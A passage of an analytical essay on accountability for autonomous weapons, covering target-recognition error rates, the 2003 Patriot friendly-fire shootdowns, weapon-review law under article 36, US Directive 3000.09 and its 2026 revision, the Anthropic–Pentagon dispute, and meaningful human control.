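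If the drone attacks the first vehicle it flags, and vehicles come into view in random order, there is a 72% chance that it hits a civilian one. Launching several drones with the same software doesn't average out the errors, because all of them are likely to make the same mistake if, for example, the local model of minibus looks like a truck in infrared.

### Test scores and thresholds

A tester can measure the 95% and the 5% on a test range, but the 28% also depends on the traffic on a particular road on a particular day, which the tester cannot know. The commander may know something about the traffic but usually did not run the tests, so someone has to combine the test results with the traffic information before anyone can estimate the risk of the attack.

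The scores can also mislead. The review *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) points out that the probability of detection ignores false positives. One common false-alarm measure divides the area of all false detections by the area of the image, so it can undercount small false alarms. Another counts false alarms per frame. A commander needs to know how likely a passing minibus is to trigger an attack, and neither measure gives that probability.

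In the table above, the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 0.5% and the drone still found 19 trucks, which requires a better classifier. Raising the threshold on the same classifier also cuts false alarms, but the drone then misses more trucks. Suppose a higher threshold lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and the detection rate to 70%. The drone now flags 14 trucks and about 5 civilian vehicles. Compared with the lower threshold, it misses 5 more trucks and puts 44 fewer civilian vehicles at risk.

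Anyone who prefers the lower threshold therefore accepts a risk to almost nine civilian vehicles for each extra truck. That looks much like a proportionality judgement, which the law expects from the people who plan or decide on an attack. In practice, an engineer may have made it by choosing the setting with the best overall score. F1, a standard score of this kind, gives equal weight to a missed target and a false alarm, though hardly anyone would consider missing a truck as bad as destroying a bus full of civilians.

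### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Published tests give some idea of how well recognition software works, but none of those below measures how often a fielded weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Most report average precision, which combines the share of objects the software finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A score of 100% means the software found every object and flagged nothing else.

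*YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on infrared images of four vehicles in a desert, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, at distances of 1 to 2.5 km. The detector scored 99.6% on new images from the same distances, but 37.7% at 3 km, half a kilometre beyond the training distances. It did best on the tank and worst on the pickup. It found 44% of the pickups, and 28% of its "pickup" detections were right. The 28% matches the figure in the example by coincidence, since the mix of vehicles was quite different. The paper did not analyse the false-alarm rate. An official who saw only the 99.6% score would have had no warning of the drop at 3 km.

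A European project tested eight families of publicly available detectors on military video that was not in their training data (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*). The video showed tanks, howitzers, cars, vans and people in France and Norway. The best detector scored 29.3%. For small objects filmed from the air, roughly what a searching drone would have to detect, none scored above 10% on a stricter version of the measure. Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results from the air but made them worse from the ground.

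These results are probably worse than those of a purpose-built weapon. Nobody had trained the detectors on military images, and the scoring penalised software that found a tank but drew a box that left out the gun barrel. But the test was also too easy in one respect. It merged military and civilian vehicles into one class, so detecting the minibus would have counted as correct.

Weather also affects detection. In one setting of *WiSE-OD* (2025), a benchmark of general infrared images, the detection score fell from 82.2 on clean images to 13.9 with simulated snow added.

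The field figures mostly don't measure how often the choice of target is wrong. CSIS reports that target recognition in Ukraine now works at about 1 km on average in combat, up from 300 metres, and at up to 2 km in good conditions. It also reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. This measures whether the drone reaches its target, so a drone that hit a minibus it had wrongly targeted would count as a success. The same study gives a false-positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by their sound. The study doesn't specify whether this means that 1.6% of Zvook's alerts are wrong, which would be excellent, or that it wrongly flags 1.6% of harmless sounds, in which case most of its alerts could be false.

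Some attacks have also reportedly taken place without human control. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its wreckage contained cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had flown fully autonomously. The missing antenna is decent evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but it doesn't establish whether the software mistook the civilians for something else or someone had programmed the drone to go there. A report a month earlier said that Ukraine had used ten drones that selected and killed Russian soldiers by themselves. The claim comes from one drone developer, and Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it.

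### Decoys and changes of status

Some errors come from deliberate deception. Russia and Ukraine both use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, and CSIS reports that these confuse both software and human operators. In the same study, CSIS also credits AI with spotting decoys that fool the human eye. Both can be true while each side adapts to the other. A strike on a decoy in a field wastes a drone, but a strike on one beside a house may kill the people inside. Camouflage can also harm civilians indirectly. If the enemy disguises its trucks, the developer has a reason to loosen the target profile so that the drone still finds them, and a looser profile also matches more minibuses.

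Other errors happen even when the software recognises everything correctly. The law protects a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded, even though he is still in uniform. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus was a lawful target because of its use, and its shape and heat need not change when that use ends. Better images would not solve this, because the missing information isn't in them. A test would also count the strike as a correct detection, so the 5% excludes errors of this kind.

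Tanks and warships are military objectives by nature, meaning they qualify because of what they are. The ICRC wants states to confine autonomous weapons to such targets because a tank is much less likely than other targets to have become a protected object by the time of the strike. That limit would exclude the bus, but it would not have saved the minibus, which the software misclassified as a military truck.

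### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. MIT Technology Review explains that its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computers classify them and show them to the crew as icons. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query, received no answer, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

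The board listed eight contributory factors, and several correspond to steps in the sequence above. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been tighter and based on the missiles Iraq actually had. The aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The army had also trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

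On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18C flown by US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his carrier (The Register, 2004). The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a US advisory panel, reported that Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With about 60 batteries deployed, it reasoned, there were possibly millions of occasions to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen, as in the thousand-vehicle calculation. The two wrong shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But US batteries carried out only 11 engagements in all, so two of the 11, or 18%, hit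 friendly aircraft.

The board also found that the friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and wondered why nobody had fixed it. Government Executive obtained an army briefing that likewise described electronic identification as having "low reliability" (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). Hawley found that a series of operational tests had already revealed misclassification, but software upgrades had not fully fixed it and the crews' training had not covered it. He warned against blaming the operators too much, because the causes went back to decisions that developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

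A crew launched the missile at the Tornado, so the attack was not autonomous under the GGE's definition. The case is still relevant because the crew had little to go on except the computer's classification. It supports Sharkey's fear that responsibility would be spread over many people, but it also counts against him because investigators traced most of the causes, including some in the software.

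### Applying the rule on doubt in advance

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains two rules for cases of doubt. Under article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52 requires an attacker in doubt to presume that a house, school or other object normally used for civilian purposes is not making an effective contribution to military action.

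Article 52 fits the ICRC's bus case well because the doubt is about how the bus is being used. In the minibus case, the software misidentified the object itself, which is more a matter of the duty to verify the target. Article 50 protects the passengers in both cases.

Soldiers at a checkpoint can apply these rules as a vehicle approaches, and wait for a better look if they are unsure. The commander who launches the drone will not get that look, and has to deal with the doubt beforehand for every vehicle the drone might hit. The ICRC likewise concludes from the law as a whole that commanders must judge in advance whether all possible strikes would be lawful, across the whole area and period of activity, taking account of any changes they could reasonably foresee.

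A developer can build part of the rule into the software by setting a high threshold, so that the drone holds fire on weak matches. But the threshold accounts only for doubts that lower the score. A person who learned that the trucks had left an hour ago, or that a school on that road had just let its pupils out, would hesitate, but the minibus would still score 0.83.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that a correct belief about who is a civilian must also rest on reliable grounds. A soldier might see someone receiving help from Médecins Sans Frontières and correctly conclude that the person is a civilian, but only by luck, because the organisation also treats fighters. The paper also describes a hypothetical drone that normally combines its own image recognition with a human operator and confirmation from other surveillance. If it loses communications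 and has only its own camera left, it may have to withdraw. The drone in the minibus case had no communications and only its own camera from the moment of launch.

The legal claim is right that a person has to apply the rule before the particular case is known, but that doesn't make compliance impossible. If only 28% of flags are right, a commander who has done the calculation knows that any vehicle the drone attacks is probably civilian, and can hardly claim to have no doubt. The same drone and software might leave almost no doubt on a closed enemy base where every vehicle is military. The protocol gives no figure for how much doubt is too much between these cases, and even if 80% of flags were right, one flagged vehicle in five would be civilian. Testers should report error rates in a form that commanders can use to judge how much doubt remains. Whether a commander who knew the rate and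 launched anyway committed a crime depends on the state of mind the law requires.

### Deciding on a class and deciding on a person

The moral claim is that the commander decided to destroy military trucks in general, so nobody decided that the particular people killed should die. In a June 2026 paper, the ICRC objects to "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines" and notes that users will likely not know who or what the weapon will strike. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if it saved lives overall.

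One argument against autonomous killing appeals to dignity. A person's death is so serious that someone ought to consider it before causing it. A weapon that kills whatever fits a profile treats its victim as an instance of a pattern. This argument applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and it would hold even if the sensors were perfect.

The legal and moral claims both describe something that already happens with mines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. An anti-vehicle mine's target profile may be little more than a certain weight, and whoever lays it doesn't know which vehicle will set it off, possibly years later. Mines are still a poor precedent for defending the drone, even though a drone that stops after 30 minutes seems restrained by comparison. Anti-personnel mines did such harm to civilians that states first restricted them, and many later joined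 a treaty banning them. A mine also stays where someone put it, so the army can fence it off or warn people, whereas the drone searches for vehicles.

Artillery is a harder test, because gunners usually cannot see the people they are about to kill, and a shell in the air cannot be diverted if a soldier surrenders or a minibus drives into its path. If morality required someone to consider each victim individually, it would rule out most artillery fire, which few people who make the dignity argument want to do. The doubt rule works better here, because somebody has chosen a place and can ask before firing whether it really is a command post. With the drone, nobody chose the minibus or the spot where it was hit. The difference becomes small when gunners shell a wide area only because the enemy may be somewhere in it, but such fire is itself hard to defend.

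A gun such as Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles, also attacks a class of target. Its designers had to settle most doubts in advance because there may be only seconds to react. These are weak objections to it, because a missile has nobody inside, cannot surrender and is military by nature. Most guns of this type also operate where there are few civilians, under a human supervisor who can cancel the attack. This defence fails when the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as in the Patriot cases, where three aircrew died because the software put their aircraft into a class meant only for missiles.

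The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that target people, but the comparison with artillery shows that it can't rest on a duty to deliberate about every victim. Soldiers who fire at someone in uniform 300 metres away don't deliberate much either, but they can hold their fire if they notice that he is limping or has thrown down his rifle. A weapon with a target profile for "soldier" can't do so unless its developer foresaw the situation and its sensors can detect it. Partly for this reason, the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating the law.

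Even so, the views of the people at risk matter in deciding what respects their dignity, and many would presumably prefer the weapon less likely to kill them. How much is lost when nobody looks at the target also depends on what the drone replaces. If the alternative was shelling the road, nobody would have seen the minibus anyway, but the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft would have been watching the video and might have noticed that the truck had passengers.

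## Review, testing and approval before a weapon is used

When a drone picks its own target, much of the care that a crew would take before firing has to be taken before launch. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I sets out a legal procedure for part of this. It requires any state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances.

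### What article 36 requires

The duty to review weapons binds the 170 or so states that have joined the protocol, including those that buy their weapons abroad. The United States has not joined but reviews weapons under its own policy. The ICRC's position paper of December 2025 calls such reviews a critical tool for every state. The protocol doesn't specify who should do the review or how. No international body checks the work, and states don't have to publish the results. Researchers usually count only about twenty states with a known review procedure. Others may review their weapons without disclosing it, but outsiders can't tell which ones do.

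A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. The reviewer then checks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. These checks consider the weapon's normal or expected use, since troops can misuse almost any weapon.

The reviewer of an artillery shell needs to know how far the fragments fly and how widely the shells scatter. Testers can measure both on a range, and the results hold fairly well elsewhere. The gunners decide what to hit, so the reviewer can leave that to them. What the drone in the minibus case hits depends on which vehicles happen to be there, how warm their engines are and how the weather affects the image. The reviewer therefore has to consider what the weapon will hit, which the law normally leaves to the people planning an attack.

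The words "in some or all circumstances" allow a reviewer to give a conditional answer. A reviewer could find the drone lawful against a closed enemy base but unlawful on a public road. That condition can protect people only if it is passed on to the commander.

The ICRC concludes that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable, because otherwise the reviewer cannot anticipate what it will do. A strict explainability requirement might exclude most neural networks, since even their developers often cannot explain why one gave a particular vehicle a score of 0.83. Predictability seems more important before a weapon is used. A tester who knows how often the software confuses minibuses with trucks at 2 km can support a decision without explaining every score, though investigators of a wrong strike will also want the explanation.

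### What a reviewer should demand

A reviewer of the drone should ask for at least the following.

| Demand | An answer that is too vague | An answer that a commander could use |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | "Military vehicles" | Four named models of truck, with a list of civilian vehicles that resemble them in infrared |
| Error rates under named conditions | "95% accurate" | False alarms per 1,000 civilian vehicles, by distance, weather and time of day |
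| Realistic tests | A flight over an empty range | Flights over mixed traffic, including local vehicles, decoys and jamming |
| Limits of use | "Use with care" | No use over public roads or beyond the tested distance |
| Rule on updates | "The manufacturer will keep the software current" | Any change to the recognition software goes back to the testers and the reviewer before troops use it |

Showing that an error rate is low takes a lot of testing. Suppose the reviewer wants evidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, roughly the rate the drone in the earlier traffic example needed for 95% of its flags to be right. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that *n* different civilian vehicles pass without a false alarm is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *f* once this chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3/*f* vehicles. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000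 vehicles if there are no false alarms, or about 4,700 if there is one.

Driving the same minibus past the camera 3,000 times would not count as 3,000 separate tests, and results from dry days may not hold in snow. Testing by day and night, in clear weather and rain, and at three distances gives 12 combinations. At 3,000 vehicles for each, that is 36,000 vehicles. Simulation can supply some of them, but only if the simulated images resemble what the real sensor would record. Few programmes are likely to test this much, which is a good reason to set narrow limits on use. On a base with almost no civilian vehicles, much weaker evidence about false alarms would be enough.

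The draft UN text discussed later also calls for tests in realistic and varied surroundings. A reviewer should also ask how a drone without a radio link stops, and what happens if the clock that counts the 30 minutes fails. The ICRC wants any weapon that its user cannot monitor and deactivate to have an effective mechanism for destroying or neutralising itself, and a backup that shuts it down.

### When the software changes

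A manufacturer's update that makes the drone better at finding camouflaged trucks may also make it mistake more minibuses for targets. The reviewer accepted error rates measured on the old version. The ICRC reads the law as requiring a state to review the weapon again if a change affects how it selects or engages targets. Under this reading, a retrained classifier would require a new review, but a new battery casing would not.

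The weapon may also need another review even if its software stays the same. Moving the drone from a desert to a town, or using it against boats, changes what it will encounter. The old test results also become less relevant if an enemy starts disguising trucks as buses.

Somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to require another review, and the office that wants the update has an incentive to call it small. A numerical rule agreed in advance would make it harder to pass off a large change as a small one. For instance, testers could run every new version on the same set of images and send it back to the reviewer if false alarms on any type of civilian vehicle rose by more than a fixed amount. They would have to add new images regularly, or developers might tune the software to the old ones.

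Software that keeps learning after approval is a worse problem. Reusable drones might, for example, retrain themselves on the vehicles they have attacked. If one drone mistakes a minibus for a truck and destroys it, it stores the image as another example of a truck and rates the next minibus as more likely to be one. After a month, ten drones with different histories are in effect ten different weapons, all untested. The approval covers only the software as it existed on the day of signing. The ICRC argues that software whose functioning changes after activation could make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful everywhere.

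The obvious remedy is to freeze the software during operations. Drones can still collect images, and developers can use them to train and test a new version. This takes time, however, and an enemy may change its camouflage every few weeks. Fast updates can also make the drone safer, for example when someone discovers that it attacks minibuses and troops need a quick correction.

### Directive 3000.09

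The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, publicly sets out the American procedure. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow the people who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. When it was released, an official quoted by Breaking Defense stressed that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. The vague wording lets the same rule cover a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts for trucks, but it also makes it hard for an inquiry to show that anyone failed to meet the rule.

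The directive relies mainly on two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgement, that the weapon will stay within the intended area and time, and that it accounts for risks to things that are not targets. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.

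Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official as one of the three reviewing officials. The three must verify that the weapon has performed acceptably in realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat it, that operators have adequate training, and that lawyers have finished their review. They must also verify that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

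The drone in the minibus case would need both reviews, because "military trucks" is a class, which neither the directive nor the GGE's chair treats as a specific group of targets. The missing radio link could be a serious obstacle, because the directive incorporates ethical principles that require the department to be able to disengage or deactivate deployed AI that shows unintended behaviour. The 30-minute cut-off limits the damage, but it gives nobody a way to stop a drone that has begun attacking minibuses.

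Some weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that the military does not intend to use in an autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft by attacking objects, such as incoming missiles, in sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels by attacking objects
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as some kinds of jamming

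Defensive weapons that are exempt from approval by the three senior officials still go through testing and legal review. The exemption makes sense for a ship's gun, but it depends on what the military intends the weapon to attack. It could cover a Patriot battery firing automatically under a crew's supervision, and in 2003 Patriots fired on two crewed aircraft after mistaking them for missiles. Ordinary tests have to catch such errors in exempt systems, because the senior officials may never review those systems.

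The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so some record should exist even when the senior reviews are waived.

However, a waiver is hard for outsiders to detect. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the review process. The public therefore cannot check whether anyone followed the published procedure. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability, among other things. That criticism is strongest on secrecy. Within the department, the directive at least identifies the officials who must approve a weapon, which article 36 does not.

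### The directive's status in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. It is not publicly clear whether the department met the deadline, so anyone judging an American weapon approved since then would first need to find out which version the officials applied.

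A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asking how the department would reduce the risks of a rapid update if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). Annual review isn't a bad idea in itself, given how quickly the software changes. Whether it weakens the safeguards depends on what the department puts in the new text.

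A related memo indicates the department's priorities, though it covers only counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the version Hegseth signed on 28 September calls for lawyers to finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Under this version, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and officials will issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November. Ten days may be plenty of time to review a net that catches small drones, but it would be very short for a weapon that chooses among targets in traffic, unless testers had already produced the kind of error rates described above.

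Congress could write the safeguards into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports one attempt in July. Congress usually passes such rules in the annual defence authorization bill, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version that month in protest over the war with Iran. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* found no further progress by the autumn.

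Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so article 36 binds it directly. Military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre review every new weapon, autonomous or not, and advise at several stages of a project. The ministry has published an account of its method but does not routinely publish the reviews. The American procedure puts more senior officials on record for autonomous weapons, but a secretary of defence can rewrite it, whereas a British minister cannot rewrite the treaty. The treaty does, however, leave the ministry to judge its own work.

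### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, which supplied its Claude AI models to the US military, refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, but he did not argue that the weapons were always wrong. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose and argued that a private company should not decide what the military may do within the law.

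Anthropic kept both exceptions. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while the case continued.

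NSPM-11 then changed the terms for suppliers in general. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* and Small Wars Journal both describe a clause to stop suppliers from disabling or degrading government AI systems without federal approval. Agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy, and waivers can last at most a year. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026), a commentary, presents the memorandum as partly a response to the Anthropic dispute. It also reports a waiver for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the National Security Agency was using. In June, the government was therefore still relying on a model from the company it had tried to exclude. The memorandum left the rules on autonomous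 weapons to the updated directive.

A developer can add to accountability by limiting how its model may be used. It may know better than the buyer where the model fails. If it warns in writing that the model cannot reliably choose targets, an official who uses the model to do so anyway cannot later plead ignorance. A developer that refuses to allow a use also forces the buyer to explain why it wants that use.

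But the limit is a term in a private contract, so the buyer can renegotiate it or go to another company. The developer usually cannot see classified operations well enough to know whether the buyer complies. The families of the minibus passengers could not use the contract to summon anyone. The wording is also a problem, because a ban on "fully autonomous" use would still allow a model to propose targets and an officer to approve each one after a glance. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

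The rule against interference by suppliers is defensible. Troops could die if a company switched off a system during a battle, and a supplier that changed a model without notice would invalidate the tests on which the model's approval was based. But the rule becomes harmful if it discourages developers from reporting faults, so contracts should protect such reports even where they forbid shutdowns.

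### What a signature adds

Suppose the testers write "not over public roads" in their report, the legal reviewer approves the drone on that condition, and the approving official omits the condition. If all three signed their documents, an investigator can trace the omission to the official. Without those documents, each could say they had assumed someone else was dealing with the restriction.

For this to work, each signature must refer to a specific claim, such as an error rate in certain weather, and a specific version of the software. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 helps with the second requirement. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes, and a person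 must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions.

A signature, like the commander's acceptance of responsibility in Ronald Arkin's scheme, becomes a formality when the signer is poorly informed or cannot refuse. A survey by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress, gives some reason to worry that signers are poorly informed. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO asked officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the department's guidelines. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early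 stage, and not all of them were weapons. But an official who must verify that monitoring is in place before a system is fielded cannot honestly do so if the project team doesn't know.

Under the September counter-drone memo, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. Requiring reasons for a refusal is reasonable, since delaying a defence can also get people killed. But if officials can approve with less explanation than they need to refuse, approval becomes the easier choice, and the file will contain the fewest reasons for the weapons that go on to kill people. Officials should have to explain both decisions in the same way. An investigator can then ask what evidence the official had when she approved the drone, and whether she had ever refused one.

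## Launching and supervising the weapon

After officials approve the drone, a commander decides whether to use it in a particular attack, and an operator enters the settings and launches it. The commander and operator are responsible for the attack only if they know certain things, make certain choices and can act on them.

| | Commander | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Know | What the drone mistakes for a truck, how often and in what weather; who uses the road at that hour | What each setting does, and which version of the software is on the drone |
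| Decide | Whether the trucks are worth the risk to civilians; the area, the time and the number of drones | Whether the settings match the order |
| Be able to do | Postpone or refuse the mission, or ask for another look at the road | Refuse to launch with wrong settings, and stop the drone while a link works |

In the minibus case, all of this had to happen before launch, because the drone had no radio link.

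### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many diplomats call the standard "meaningful human control", though states have negotiated over whether to write "judgement", "control" or both. Under this standard, people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control. She helps cause the attack, but she has neither the information nor the options to decide anything.

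In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn "meaningful human control" into conditions that engineers and officials could use. They started from a theory of human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia who stays indoors when he knows he should go out to help someone in the street fails the first test, because his behaviour doesn't respond to a reason he recognises. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second test, because those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, so they apply both tests to the people and the machine together.

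The test about reasons becomes a condition they call tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. For example, it would have to detect whether children were at the target and change its behaviour if they were. Getting the right answer once isn't enough, which they illustrate with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The software did well, but it was looking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

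The drone in the minibus case has the same defect. The commander's reason for attacking was that the vehicles were military trucks, and she had a strong reason to spare anything else, but the drone responded to a warm shape. On a closed enemy base, nearly everything with that shape is a military truck, so the drone's behaviour follows her reasons well enough to satisfy the condition, but on a public road it doesn't. A commander can therefore improve tracking without changing the software, by choosing where to use the drone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly point out that if self-driving cars cannot cope with cyclists, a city can give the cars their own lanes.

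They accept that software may be probabilistic and suggest setting a reasonable threshold for reliability, but do not say what it should be. The drone in the traffic example would fail any reasonable threshold, because only 28% of its flags were right. If 95% were right, whether that was reliable enough would depend on the purpose of the attack and on who was wrongly flagged in the other 5%.

A weapon can meet the tracking condition even when the attack is wrong. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, the weapon is doing what she wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count it as under her control, which makes her easy to blame.

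The ownership test becomes tracing, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. This understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

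Suppose that the developer knew about the problem with minibuses but assumed that commanders would keep the drone away from public roads. The commander knew that she would have to answer for the attack but believed that the drone could recognise a minibus. The developer had the knowledge that the condition requires and the commander had the sense of responsibility, but neither had both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost exactly this combination and conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap. An organisation could have closed this gap with a briefing. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) likewise treats users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key part of control.

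The condition can be satisfied too easily, though. An officer with a 300-page manual and an hour to plan is "in a position to understand" the drone only in a thin sense, and an army could use that to blame her. It would be fairer to ask what she had time to learn and whether anyone had checked that she understood it. Also, one person anywhere in the design or use of the weapon can satisfy the condition. A developer who fully understands the drone and expects blame might do so without knowing anything about the road, and the passengers' families would still want to question someone who knew about it.

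### Limits on the attack

A commander can make an attack easier to foresee by restricting it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, lists the restrictions in the draft the GGE was then debating. They cover the type of target, the area, the time, the scale and number of attacks, who may change the mission, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Each restriction also disadvantages the attacker in some way.

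Restricting the type of target reduces what the commander has to predict. If the target profile covers only tanks, she needs to know whether anything else nearby looks like a tank, which is much easier to judge than whether anything looks like a truck. The enemy can exploit the restriction by moving ammunition in ordinary trucks, which the army would then have to attack by other means or leave alone. Jamming doesn't weaken the restriction, because the profile is loaded before launch.

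Someone can look at what is in a small area, so an inquiry can ask the commander what she saw there instead of what she assumed about a whole district. The drawback is that a drone that stops at the boundary will lose trucks that drive out of the area. A boundary also works only if the drone can determine its own position. Satellite navigation can be jammed, so the drone needs another way to find its position, such as comparing the ground below with stored images. It also needs a rule that it may not attack when its position is uncertain.

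Time limits matter because traffic changes and because every extra vehicle is another chance of error. Suppose two civilian vehicles a minute come into the drone's view and the software wrongly flags 0.5% of them. If no truck turns up first, the chance of at least one false match is about 26% over 30 minutes and about 10% over ten minutes. A shorter flight will also find fewer trucks, so the army may need more flights. It would make sense to count the limit from when somebody last looked at the road, not from launch, because if the last photograph was two hours old at launch, it will be two and a half hours old by the end of a 30-minute flight.

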